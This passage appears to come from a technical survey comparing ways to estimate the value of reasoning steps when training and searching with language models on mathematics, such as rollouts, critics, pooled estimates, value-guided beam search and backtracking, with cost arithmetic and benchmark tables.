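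A suitable prover may also become unsuitable as the policy improves. Setlur and colleagues can test whether a given prover should help a fixed policy, but they have no automatic way to choose one for a changing policy. In their experiments, they kept the prover fixed throughout training. They expect that updating it would increase the gains, but could not test this.

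## What each method costs

Computation used to estimate step values could instead be used to train on more solutions. Rollouts use it to generate text, most of which the policy never trains on. A critic requires little or no extra text, but it takes up memory and must be trained. Which method needs more resources depends mainly on how long the solutions are and how many points in them need a value.

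### Counting the extra tokens

Suppose a solution has $L$ tokens in $n$ steps of equal length. After $i$ steps, a rollout still has about $L(1 - i/n)$ tokens to write. VinePPO's $K$ rollouts from each prefix therefore add a total of

$$K \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} L\left(1 - \frac{i}{n}\right) = K\,\frac{n+1}{2}\,L \approx \frac{Kn}{2}\,L$$

With $K = 9$, a ten-step solution needs about 45 times its own length in extra text, and a forty-step solution about 180 times. (The exact sums are 49.5 and 184.5.)

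If steps stay the same length, longer solutions have more restart points and longer rollouts, so the extra text grows with the square of the solution's length. A 300-token solution in ten steps needs about 15,000 extra tokens, while a 10,000-token solution has 333 steps of the same size and needs about 15 million.

Restarting late takes much less computation. Qian and colleagues generate eight endings from the 90% mark, each about a tenth of the original length, so together they add 0.8 times the original text. Eight endings from the halfway point would add four times the original text.

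### Why VinePPO's iterations were not fifty times slower

Kazemnejad and colleagues timed PPO and VinePPO on MATH using the same hardware. The last two columns show how much sooner VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy.

| Model | PPO, seconds per iteration | VinePPO, seconds per iteration | Slowdown | Reduction in iterations | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 | 380 | 4.8× | 9× | 3.0× |
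| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 | 583 | 1.9× | 2.8× | 1.51× |

The slowdown is far below 45 because generating the original solutions takes very little of a PPO iteration. With the 7B model, the sampling software generated up to 30,000 tokens per second on eight H100 GPUs. If the 512 solutions in a batch average 300 tokens, generating them takes about five seconds. Multiplying by 49.5 gives about 250 seconds of extra sampling, close to the measured difference of 271. The rest of PPO's 312 seconds is spent on other work, such as training the two networks and loading the updated policy into the sampling software.

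On GSM8K, where solutions are shorter, the 7B model's iterations were faster with VinePPO than with PPO, presumably because the rollouts took less time than running and training the critic.

For the 7B model, the figures in the table are consistent, since 2.8 divided by 1.9 is about 1.5. The figures for the 1.1B model are not, because nine times fewer iterations, each 4.8 times slower, would cut the total time by a factor of 1.9 instead of 3.0. The paper does not explain this gap. One possible reason is that the iteration times are averages, which may not describe the part of training before VinePPO overtook PPO. Even a factor of 1.9 would favour VinePPO.

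VinePPO's time saving also depends on the software. If better engineering cut PPO's iteration on the 7B model below about 150 seconds but VinePPO's extra sampling still took 271 seconds, VinePPO would be more than 2.8 times slower per iteration and would no longer save time overall. Faster sampling would increase the saving.

Auxiliary rollouts take much longer when solutions are long. At 30,000 tokens per second, generating them for 512 solutions of 10,000 tokens each, with a value estimated after every 30 tokens, would take about three days per update.

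### What a critic costs

According to Kazemnejad and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter critic and its optimizer, the part of the training software that tracks past gradients, need 112 GB of memory, or 16 bytes per parameter. Adding them doubles the memory that PPO uses for its networks. An H100 has 80 GB, so even this critic has to be split across more than one GPU. At the same rate, a 70-billion-parameter critic would fill 14 H100s before processing any text.

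The critic also has to process each finished solution once to predict its values and again for its own training. A common rule of thumb is that passing one token through a network with $N$ parameters takes about $2N$ arithmetic operations, and training on it takes about $6N$. The next table applies this rule to each token of a solution, assuming one training pass and a critic as large as the policy.

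| Method | Generating the solution | Training the policy | Estimating values | Total | Relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2N | 6N | 0 | 8N | 1 |
| PPO with a critic | 2N | 6N | 8N | 16N | 2 |
| VinePPO, 10 steps, K = 9 | 2N | 6N | 99N | 107N | 13 |
| VinePPO, 40 steps, K = 9 | 2N | 6N | 369N | 377N | 47 |

By this count, a critic requires as much arithmetic as generating four more solutions, while per-step rollouts require as much as generating fifty or more. The count leaves out attention, which takes more computation per token as the text gets longer, and the fact that GPUs usually generate text less efficiently than they process finished text. VinePPO's real slowdown relative to PPO was smaller than one would expect from the table, partly because both methods trained on each batch twice and partly because overhead took up much of each iteration.

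Pretraining the critic takes extra compute once. Yuan and colleagues got their best results with 100 pretraining steps. At 512 solutions per pretraining step, each with ten reasoning steps, the policy would have to generate 51,200 solutions, about as much text as VinePPO's auxiliary rollouts contain in two iterations. This is a small addition for a team that already trains for hundreds of iterations. The critic that Hou and colleagues used needed much more data, but a team can reuse a pretrained critic in later runs that start from the same policy.

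Shan and colleagues' generative critic uses more computation, about 2.1 times as much as PPO per iteration. It writes about 300 tokens per judgment, however much of the solution remains. For a 600-token solution, an average rollout is also about 300 tokens, so judging a prefix generates about as much text as one rollout from it. For a 20,000-token solution, an average rollout is 10,000 tokens, the length of about 33 judgments, though the critic would have to read the prefix for each one.

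### Finding the first error by binary search

If the labels for a process reward model only need to mark the first error in a failed solution, a binary search needs far fewer rollouts than estimating a value at every step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which uses this approach.

The search takes a solution with a wrong answer and runs rollouts from its midpoint. If any rollout reaches the right answer, the search moves to the second half. If all of them fail, it moves to the first half. It then tests the middle of the remaining part and repeats until one step is left. A 32-step solution needs five tests, or 40 rollouts at eight per test, compared with 248 rollouts to test all 31 intermediate prefixes.

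This works perfectly when an error makes success impossible, because every prefix that contains the error then fails the test. But real errors are often recoverable. After a slip like the one in step 3 of the worked solution, at least one of eight rollouts would almost certainly reach the correct answer, and the search would move past the error.

The search can also mistake a correct prefix for an incorrect one. If the prefix has a success rate of 0.20, all eight rollouts fail 17% of the time. The search then discards the half that contains the real error and never tests it again. Checking every step would produce the same wrong label for that prefix, but the labels of neighbouring steps could reveal the mistake.

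OmegaPRM saves its rollouts in a tree so that later searches on the same problem can reuse them, and it treats failed rollouts as new solutions to search. It therefore produces many labels with the compute otherwise needed for a few. Weighting steps in PPO, however, requires more than the location of the first error.

### Sharing rollouts in a tree

In a tree of rollouts, the same text can serve as part of several solutions, contribute to several estimates and train the policy.

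Guo and colleagues' three-level tree, with six branches at every point, makes 216 complete solutions. If each segment is a third of a solution, the tree contains

$$\frac{6 + 36 + 216}{3} = 86$$

solutions' worth of text. Generating 216 separate solutions would take 2.5 times as much and would provide no values for the points in between. The tree provides 42 of them, one after each opening and middle segment, with no further sampling.

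*TreeRL* (2025) generates several complete answers, finds the tokens where the policy was least certain, and samples new endings from there rather than from points fixed in advance. A step's value is the share of answers continuing from it that are correct. The method credits the step for its improvement in value over both the previous branching point and the start of the solution.

A tree saves text by having solutions share their openings, which makes the solutions more alike. The 216 solutions share six openings, so if all six use a poor approach, they give the policy no evidence about a better one. With the same amount of text, the policy could generate 86 independent solutions, each with its own opening, or solutions to many more problems.

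### Pooling solutions to the same problem

Group-based methods already sample several solutions to each problem, and many of these solutions pass through similar intermediate states. Chen and colleagues use the solutions' outcomes to estimate step values without new rollouts.

Their simpler method, Numca, identifies a point in a solution by the numbers that have appeared so far. It averages the final rewards of all solutions to the problem that reached the same set of numbers. Suppose ten of 40 solutions to the counting problem reach the same set, including 33, 20 and the false count of 7, and three of the ten still reach the correct answer. Numca then assigns a value of 0.30 to the point after the miscount in all ten, regardless of wording. This needs only a dictionary of counts and total rewards, so the added computation is negligible.

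The matching is crude because a solution that mentions one additional number goes into a separate entry, and if no other solution shares that entry, the estimate is simply that solution's reward. On science questions, where few numbers appear, Numca was no more accurate than the group average.

The other method, Hista, compares hidden states, the vectors that the policy computes for each token. It condenses the last layer's vectors into a shorter sequence and marks points at regular intervals. To compare two prefixes, it matches each vector in the longer one with the nearest vector in the shorter one and adds up the distances. It estimates a prefix's value by averaging the final rewards of its 66 nearest neighbours, giving closer ones more weight.

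Matching nearest vectors is important because the same idea can appear at different places in two solutions. When Chen and colleagues compared vectors at the same position instead, the average error on problems with many numbers rose from 0.142 to 0.208.

The table compares the two methods with fresh rollouts on the team's State Value Estimation Benchmark. The figures are average errors for a 3-billion-parameter policy, with 40 solutions per problem available to pool.

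| Subject | Numca | Hista | 1 rollout per prefix | 2 rollouts per prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with many numbers | 0.132 | 0.142 | 0.223 | 0.133 |
| General mathematics | 0.194 | 0.145 | 0.235 | 0.160 |
| Science | 0.217 | 0.173 | 0.272 | 0.188 |
| General questions | 0.200 | 0.157 | 0.283 | 0.139 |
| Programming | 0.154 | 0.119 | 0.162 | 0.113 |

Hista is about as accurate as two rollouts per prefix. For a ten-step solution, those rollouts would add 11 times as much text as the original. Hista added less than a second to training steps that took between 20 and 62 seconds. But with Qwen3-8B-Base on problems with many numbers, a single rollout was more accurate than Hista, with an average error of 0.062 compared with 0.093, probably because most prefixes there had a nearly certain outcome. A team that samples only eight solutions per problem would also have far fewer to pool.

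Chen and colleagues prove that Hista's weighting cannot be more biased than the plain group average, but only by assuming that the weights shift the estimate in the right direction and not too far, so the real evidence is experimental. Adding Hista to DAPO training raised the average over eight mathematics benchmarks by 0.5 to 1.6 points on five Qwen2.5 base models. On four Qwen3 models, the change ranged from −0.4 to +2.3 points. These gains are modest, but Hista adds almost no computation.

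The neighbours of a prefix can include other points in the same solution, which share its final reward. The estimate is then computed partly from the outcome it is compared with, which may bias the update.

### Reading a value from the policy's own states

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) presents POISE, which avoids this kind of leak. POISE replaces the critic with a linear regression on the policy's hidden states. Its inputs are the average states near the end of the problem and near the end of the reasoning, plus three measures of the policy's uncertainty about its tokens, for a total of 5,123 numbers with Qwen3-4B. The policy already computes these states during training, so POISE needs no second language model.

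The hidden states at the end of an answer partly indicate whether the answer is correct. If the regression used them to predict a baseline for that same answer, correct answers would get a high baseline and lose part of their credit. POISE therefore samples two answers to each problem independently and predicts the baseline for each from the hidden states of the other. Because the answers are independent, the states used for the baseline cannot bias the average update.

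POISE also lets the policy train on more problems. Choi and colleagues show that if a batch of $B$ answers contains $m$ answers to each problem, the covariance of the update (its variance in many dimensions) is

$$\frac{1}{B}\,\Sigma_w + \frac{m}{B}\,\Sigma_b$$

where $\Sigma_w$ measures how much updates differ between answers to the same problem and $\Sigma_b$ how much they differ between problems. With a given baseline, sampling eight answers per problem makes the second term four times as large as sampling two. GRPO needs large groups to get an accurate baseline, so it pays for that accuracy with less variety.

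The team trained two models on six subjects, including mathematics and programming, and gave every method the same GPU time.

| Method | Answers per problem | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 2 | 56.4% | 48.3% |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.8% | 48.0% |
| POISE | 2 | 58.1% | 49.9% |

In a separate test on mathematics alone, POISE averaged 50.1% over seven benchmarks, and PPO with a full-sized critic averaged 49.3%. When the baseline came from the same answer it was applied to, the average fell to 40.7%. That version used one answer per problem, but the size of the drop suggests that letting information from an answer leak into its own baseline substantially hurts performance.

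POISE predicts one value per problem, so it gives the mistake in step 3 and the correction in step 4 the same weight. Choi and colleagues leave values for individual tokens to future work. However, ordinary critics also learned mostly how hard each problem was, so POISE may provide much of the same benefit with a small fraction of the compute.

### Letting a critic replace the end of a rollout

Most critic-based methods still require the policy to finish every solution, because they compare the critic's prediction with the final reward. The method in *Trust the Critic More*, called Actor-Critic with Action Chunking (AC2), stops many solutions early and uses the critic's prediction in place of the reward.

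AC2 stores complete solutions from recent training and cuts them at random multiples of 10,000 tokens. From each cut, the policy samples 16 continuations of up to 10,000 tokens, which the team calls chunks. The critic predicts a value $v_i$ at the end of each unfinished one, and a continuation that finishes gets its actual reward. The advantage is

$$\hat A_i = v_i - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} v_j$$

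This corresponds to $\lambda = 0$ with a whole chunk as the action, so any error in the critic's comparison of two chunks directly affects the update. Generating only chunks can save many tokens. With a limit of 50,000 tokens per solution, 16 full continuations from a cut at 20,000 tokens could take 480,000 tokens, while 16 chunks take at most 160,000.

In AC2, the policy network also serves as the critic. Its prompt contains the problem, the partial solution and, where possible, an earlier successful solution, and it outputs a value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. AC2 therefore needs no second network in memory, although it keeps separate optimizer data for training the critic.

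The team does not trust the critic on every problem at once. At first, the policy completes all 16 continuations, and AC2 compares their average reward with the critic's prediction at the cut. It starts using chunks on a problem only when it meets three conditions:

- The critic's average error over all prefixes in the last five training steps is below 0.20.
- Its most recently measured error on this problem is below 0.18.
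- The policy has solved the problem at least once.

AC2 still runs full continuations for a quarter of the problems that meet the conditions, to check that the critic remains accurate. By training step 200, about 70% of the sampled problems met the conditions.

In one experiment, the team dropped the test on individual problems and trusted the critic everywhere once its overall error was low enough. The score fell from 13.6% to 13.1% between steps 30 and 40. A similar run that kept the test reached 15.3%, when only 18% of its sampled problems had passed.

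Unlike the other tasks here, this one has no verified answers. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 5,200 olympiad proof problems, and another language model graded each proof from 0 to 7. The critic therefore predicts an expected grade instead of a probability of success. The method might work less well with checked answers, because partial marks give the critic more information than a single right-or-wrong result. It might also work better, because an answer checker makes fewer mistakes than a model that grades proofs.

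On IMO-ProofBench, a test of 60 olympiad-level problems, GRPO's score peaked at 18.5%. AC2 passed that score with 2.5 times fewer decoding FLOPs (the arithmetic operations used to generate text) and later peaked at 20.6%. It needed 90 training steps instead of 120 and generated less text in each. A version of GRPO that also restarted from stored solutions but completed every continuation did much worse, so restarting alone does not explain the gain.

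Decoding FLOPs don't include the critic's predictions, grading or network training. In AC2's main run, GPU time tracked decoding FLOPs fairly closely (correlation 0.87), with a fixed overhead of about six GPU-hours per step. If the same linear relationship held for GRPO, AC2 would reduce GPU time by a factor of about 2.3 instead of 2.5. This is only a rough check, because GRPO has no critic to run and trains on longer texts.

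The critic was moderately accurate. At step 80, the average value of a group of 16 chunks differed from the average final reward of their full continuations by 0.065 on average. In about a third of the groups, every continuation had finished within its chunk, so the error was zero by definition. Where all 16 values came from the critic, the average difference was 0.106. The critic's advantages correlated at only 0.39 with those based on final rewards, but final rewards are noisy, so even a perfect critic would not match them exactly.

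Long chunks seem to be necessary. With chunks of 2,000 tokens, the score peaked at 16.6% and then fell to 13.6%. That run also placed the cuts closer together, so chunk length may not be the only cause, but two long passages should be easier for a critic to compare than two short ones. AC2 therefore provides little evidence about whether a critic can be trusted with single lines. It also has to revisit each problem repeatedly to measure the critic's error on it, which makes it hard to use when there are so many problems that each appears only once.

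### Comparing the methods at equal compute

AC2 shows that a good critic can save a great deal of computation compared with GRPO, but it does not compare the critic with per-step rollouts. The main results for VAPO, SAO, TPPO and the generative critic also compare them with ordinary PPO or with group-based methods such as GRPO. The VinePPO experiments come closest to the missing comparison, since they measured running time on the same hardware. They show that rollouts beat an ordinary critic on short solutions, but their critic lacked later repairs such as value pretraining and bounded predictions, so they do not establish whether rollouts would beat a repaired one.

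A fair test would start both methods from the same model and use the same problems, answer checker, length limit and rule for updating the policy. It would run them on the same GPUs for the same total time, counting critic pretraining and every auxiliary rollout. Using the same GPUs also accounts for memory, because VinePPO could use the memory a critic would occupy to run more rollouts at once.

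Giving each method the same number of training solutions would favour rollouts. By the arithmetic above, one ten-step solution with nine rollouts per prefix takes as much compute as nearly seven solutions with a critic, or 13 with GRPO. Each team should choose its own batch size, number of rollouts, restart points and critic size, with an equal budget for tuning them. The comparison should also include GRPO, with its whole budget spent on complete answers, to test whether the extra compute used by the other two methods is worthwhile.

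The test would need several budgets, because Wei and colleagues found that critics helped most with small batches and that GRPO caught up as batches grew. It would also need both short and long solutions. VinePPO could run unchanged on 300-token solutions, where nine rollouts after every step are practical. That would take too much compute at 20,000 tokens, so the rollout method would have to restart from a few chosen points, as Guo and colleagues and Qian and colleagues do.

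## Which estimates guide the choice of steps better

Rollouts are less useful in search than in training, because a new problem has no known answer to check them against. The scores usually have to come from a trained network, although some tasks have a test that can replace the answer key. A proof checker can verify a formal proof, and unit tests can catch many errors in a program. Agreement among the model's own answers is a weaker substitute. In the worked solution about multiples of 3 and 5, 70% of the rollouts after the slip in step 3 fail, and most of those would answer 46. Taking the most common answer among all the rollouts after the slip as correct would therefore select 46 and give the slip a high score. Adding rollouts from correct versions of step 3 would probably make 47 the most common answer, and the slip would then get its true value of 0.30.

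A network can also score the rollouts. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, generated one rollout from each partial solution and had the network score the completed solution. On MATH, this raised the share of selections that kept at least one promising partial solution by 1.7 percentage points compared with scoring the partial solutions directly, a small gain given that every one of them needs a rollout.

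### Reranking and beam search

The simplest use of a score is reranking. In *best-of-N*, the model writes N complete solutions and the system returns the one with the highest score. A *majority vote* returns the most common answer without using scores. A *weighted vote* adds up the scores of solutions that give the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

*Beam search* scores solutions before they are finished. It might keep four partial solutions, generate eight versions of the next step for each, score all 32 and continue from the best four. Unlike reranking, which compares finished solutions that often have different answers, beam search needs a network that can compare half-written ones. It also can't recover a good partial solution after discarding it.

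### Two ways to spend 8,000 rollouts

Suppose a team can run 8,000 rollouts to train its scoring network, and each solution has ten steps. It could take 100 solutions, run eight rollouts from each prefix, and label each prefix with its success rate. Or it could generate 8,000 whole solutions and label every prefix in a solution with that solution's outcome.

| | Eight rollouts per prefix | Whole solutions |
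|---|---|---|
| Labelled prefixes | 1,000 | 80,000 |
| Standard deviation of one label at a value of 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Labels within one solution | Independent errors | All the same number |
| Text generated, in whole solutions | About 4,500 | 8,000 |

The whole solutions require more text than the rollouts because most rollouts start partway through a solution. With the same amount of text, the team could generate about 4,500 whole solutions, which would still provide labels for 45,000 prefixes.

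All ten labels from one solution repeat the same outcome, so they contain much less information than ten independent labels would. The network has to compare many solutions to learn that the slip in step 3 is harmful, whereas eight rollouts from just before the slip and eight from just after it would probably show the drop in success rate directly.

Whole solutions are better for learning about common mistakes. Suppose 1% of prefixes end with a wrongly rounded division, and their values average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The rollout data would contain about ten such prefixes, so the average of their labels would have a standard error of about 0.07. The 8,000 whole solutions would contain about 800, mostly with separate outcomes, and the standard error would be below 0.02. Coverage matters more than precise labels if the network can recognize the mistake in different problems,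 but otherwise the extra examples are of little use.

Real datasets often fall between these extremes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, collected 14 solutions per problem from models of four sizes. They cut each solution at four random points and had a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model write one rollout from each cut. They labelled every position in the rollout with its outcome, but left the text before the cut unlabelled. Because the same small model wrote everything after each labelled position, all the labels measure that model's success rate. The final dataset had 2.5 million rollouts from about 45,000 problems.

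Another approach estimates each step's success rate from complete solutions. In *SCOPE*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) generated 64 solutions per problem, translated each step into Python code and merged solutions whose code began the same way. Each step's label is the share of solutions passing through it that reached the right answer. This method took about 5% of the computation used for the *Math-Shepherd* dataset, but 27% of the steps had no code to compare and stayed separate.

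### Outcome-trained networks against step labels

The case for training on outcomes goes back to Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*. They argued that search should favour steps likely to lead to the right answer, and that a correct step may not be one of them. One of their tests was the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers to make 24. With 1, 1, 4 and 6, the step "4 + 6 = 10" is correct arithmetic, but it leaves 1, 1 and 10, which can't make 24.

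In this game, labels for whether a step was correct agreed with labels for whether it was both correct and useful only 57% of the time. The search succeeded when guided by a network trained on outcomes, but not by one trained on correctness. In GSM8K, the two kinds of label agreed 98.6% of the time, and the networks performed alike. With 20 candidates per step, 65.8% of the solutions found with the outcome-trained network were correct, compared with 65.9% for the correctness-trained network. These step labels did not come from rollouts, so the experiment shows when usefulness and correctness differ, but does not compare whole solutions with rollout labels.

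Wang and colleagues included a network trained on rollout labels in their comparison. They used each scorer to guide the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 120 competition problems, with a budget of 256 solutions per problem.

| Scoring network | Weighted vote over complete solutions | Beam search, then weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Their value model, 1.5B | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Trained to rank complete solutions, 1.5B | 40.6% | 42.3% |
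| *Math-Shepherd* process reward model, 7B | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen process reward model, 7B | 39.8% | 40.2% |
| None (majority vote) | 39.7% | – |

The value model did best, though it and the ranking model were the smallest. But the process reward models were trained on much shorter solutions, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek model's long reasoning was unlike these models' training data. The ranking model also beat both process reward models in search, though it was trained on complete solutions from the new dataset, without step labels. Training on similar data may therefore explain much of the value model's lead. Search added 2.5 points, or three problems out of 120.

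The value model worked best when it chose between blocks of 4,096 tokens, and shorter blocks gave worse results. This fits the earlier evidence that critics compare long passages better than single steps. The value model's advantage over a majority vote shrank as the generator became stronger, from 5.9 points with a 7-billion-parameter model to 1.4 points with a 14-billion-parameter one. On AIME 2025, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 67.0% with a majority vote and 59.6% with the value model.

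Yu, Li and Wang compared outcome-trained value models with process reward models trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels. They measured how often at least one finished solution was correct, and compared beam search with the same number of ordinary attempts. The table shows the differences in percentage points for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, by difficulty.

| Network and number of finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
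|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-trained, 1 solution | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Rollout labels, 1 solution | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| Outcome-trained, 32 solutions | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| Rollout labels, 32 solutions | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

The outcome-trained network did better throughout, but with 32 solutions both were worse than no guidance. Beam search also used more computation, because it generated eight candidates for every step it kept. Its lead with one solution may therefore come partly from the extra text, and its losses with 32 are worse than they look.

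This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels either. The outcome-trained network learned from 100 solutions per problem written by the model it would guide. The *Math-Shepherd* labels came from other models, and some were missing. The measure also favours varied attempts, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 answers is right, even if the system couldn't identify the right one.

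More recently, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reported a similar result using a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy and keeping four partial solutions at each step. An outcome-trained value model remained competitive, while a process reward model trained on automatically generated step labels did much worse. The paper's own method, which combines step labels with outcomes, beat the outcome-trained model by 4.9% on both test sets when it had the larger scoring network and 12 candidates per partial solution. Adding step labels to outcomes can evidently help, even if step labels alone are a poor substitute.

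For reranking, step labels have done somewhat better. Xu and colleagues used their network to choose the best of eight solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The chosen solutions averaged 64.9% over six benchmarks, against 60.0% with the *Math-Shepherd* process reward model and 64.7% with a majority vote. Their network started from the same Qwen model that wrote the solutions, which probably gave it an advantage over the *Math-Shepherd* model. When they merged steps without translating them into code, the average was 64.0%, so better matching seems to have helped a little.

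No experiment here compares the two kinds of label using the same model, problems and number of generated tokens. The results support training on outcomes as a way to guide search that takes little compute and often works better, but they don't show that labels from eight rollouts per prefix are worse than labels from whole solutions when everything else is equal.

### Why the highest score is often too high

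A scoring network's errors differ from text to text, and Pan and colleagues note that small changes in wording can shift a score substantially. A search that picks the candidate with the highest score therefore tends to pick one whose score is too high.

Suppose eight candidates all have a true value of 0.50, and the network's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest score will average 0.64, or 0.71 with 32 candidates. This overestimate does no harm while the candidates are equally good. Now suppose that one has a true value of 0.70 and the rest remain at 0.50.

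| Number of candidates | Chance that the best one gets the highest score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 92% |
| 8 | 71% |
| 32 | 48% |

Extra candidates are a problem mainly when good ones are rare. If four of the 32 had a value of 0.70, one of them would get the highest score about 88% of the time. Generating more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is good, but also that a bad one receives an inflated score.

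Joo and Klabjan (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* and show how the risk grows with depth. If a search has a 5% chance of losing its last promising prefix at each step, it has a 60% chance of still having one after ten steps, but only a 13% chance after forty. Keeping several partial solutions helps because the search then fails only if several bad candidates outrank all the good ones at once.

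Experiments by Yu, Li and Wang suggest that such losses are common. When search guided by an outcome-trained network failed on MATH with DeepSeekMath, the model had usually produced promising prefixes at every step. In 80% of the failures, the network had discarded all of them at some point. The tree searches in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) did not beat best-of-N on 23 problems, despite using more computation, and the scores became less reliable later in the solution.

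A search guided by exact values can still choose the worse candidate, because these values measure how often the policy succeeds without guidance. Suppose one candidate leaves a single hard step, which the policy gets right 60% of the time, and another leaves seven easier steps, each of which it gets right 90% of the time. Their values are 0.6 and $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$. If the search can generate two versions of every remaining step and recognize a correct one, the chances of success rise to 84% and 93%, so the candidate with the lower value is the better choice.

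### Ways to rely less on the top score

The simplest remedy is to choose partly at random. Yu, Li and Wang gave higher-scoring candidates a greater chance of being kept, without always keeping the top ones. On MATH, this raised the share of selections that kept a promising prefix by 2.8 to 6.1 percentage points. The gain grew as they added randomness, which suggests that the ranking contained little useful information at those points.

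Ending the search with a weighted vote reduces the damage from scoring errors. Suppose six solutions reach the answer 47, each with a score of 0.60, and one reaches 46 with a score of 0.85. Best-of-N returns 46 because it has the highest single score. A weighted vote adds up the scores for each answer and returns 47, by 3.60 to 0.85. Wang and colleagues found that beam search improved on reranking only when it ended with a weighted vote.

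Voting and random choice help less when the network makes the same mistake on many similar solutions. Joo and Klabjan therefore penalize similarity when deciding which partial solutions to keep. Their *maximin* search chooses a set $q$ of fixed size to maximise

$$\sum_{i \in q} s_i \;-\; B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j \in q} K_{ij}}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of candidate $i$, $K_{ij}$ measures the similarity of two candidates from 0 to 1, and $B$ reflects how wrong the scores might be. The penalty is the largest total error that the chosen set could have if similar candidates have similar errors.

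Suppose two nearly identical candidates score 0.80 and 0.79, and a very different one scores 0.74. With $B = 0.2$, keeping the similar pair gives 1.59 − 0.40 = 1.19, while keeping the candidates that scored 0.80 and 0.74 gives 1.54 − 0.28 = 1.26. The search therefore keeps the more varied pair, so if the network has overrated one approach, the other is still available.

Joo and Klabjan tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model and two generators. The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems.

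| Generator and number of solutions | Best-of-N | Ordinary beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Ordinary beam search beat best-of-N in only one of the four rows, while maximin search beat both in all four and added less than 1% to the running time. The paper's average improvement of 17 to 35% over beam search sounds much larger because it is relative and includes AIME, where a rise from 4.4% to 8.9% counts as a doubling.

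Another option is to let the search backtrack. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) study systems that choose each continuation at random, with probability proportional to the model's own probability times the estimated value. They show that small errors can build up even in these systems. Suppose two letters are equally good at every position, but the network's value estimate for one of them is 10% too high. The system will choose that letter 52.4% of the time. This is hard to notice in a text of ten letters, but a text of 10,000 letters will contain that letter about 5,240 times instead of 5,000, far outside the normal range of variation.

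The VGB method weights the option of deleting the last step by the current prefix's estimated value, and each continuation by its probability times its estimated value. If the estimates are exact, the continuations' weights add up to the value of the current prefix, so going back is as likely as going forward. Suppose the network gave a prefix a value of 0.80 but gives its two equally likely continuations only 0.20 and 0.10, which shows that 0.80 was too high. The continuations' weights are 0.10 and 0.05, so the next move is a step back with probability 0.80/0.95, or 84%.

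Rohatgi and colleagues prove that backtracking prevents errors from building up if every estimate is within a constant factor of the true value and an exact check is available at the end. However, the number of moves grows at least as fast as the square of the solution's length. The guarantee is weaker without an exact check, which is usually unavailable for a new mathematics problem. The experiments covered small tasks such as balancing brackets and writing test cases for a Python function, so they don't show whether backtracking is worth the extra computation in long mathematical solutions.

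### From graded rewards to right or wrong answers

Many guidance methods were designed for graded rewards, such as a score for how helpful or polite a response is. They aim to produce responses with high rewards without moving too far from the original model. A common target gives a response $y$ the probability

$$\pi^{*}(y) \propto \pi(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the original model's probability, $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ controls how strongly the reward counts. To guide individual steps, a system needs the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the ways a prefix might continue.

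If the reward is 0 or 1, this average depends only on the prefix's value $V$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{R/\beta}\big] = 1 + \big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big)V$$

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the 1 at the start becomes negligible for any prefix with a positive value. The system then chooses each step with probability proportional to $\pi(u \mid s)\,V(s')$, where $s'$ is the prefix after step $u$. This probability is how often the model would write that step among solutions that turn out to be correct. In the worked solution, the policy makes the slip about 9% of the time after step 2. Guidance lowers this to about 5% with $\beta = 1$ and to 3% in the limit.

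Because the value is now a probability, the network can be trained as a classifier. Wang and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether a rollout would be correct, incorrect or unfinished at the length limit, and used the probability of "correct" as the value. For graded rewards, they suggest dividing the reward range into bins, predicting the probability of each bin and averaging the bins' values, weighted by probability.

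Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, also distinguishes more finely between low probabilities of success than squared error does. Predicting 0.05 for a value of 0.01 adds as much squared error as predicting 0.54 for a value of 0.50. With cross-entropy, the first mistake adds nearly eight times as much loss as the second. This is useful on hard problems, where a search may have to choose between candidates that all have low values.

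If every candidate has a value of exactly zero, no loss function can help choose between them. A graded reward might still favour a half-right solution over a worthless one, but a right-or-wrong reward gives every rollout 0 when all the answers are wrong. With $\beta$ above zero, the guidance then leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. In the limit, all the weights are zero and the rule can't select a candidate. In some experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues let the ordinary sampling method restart when this happened.

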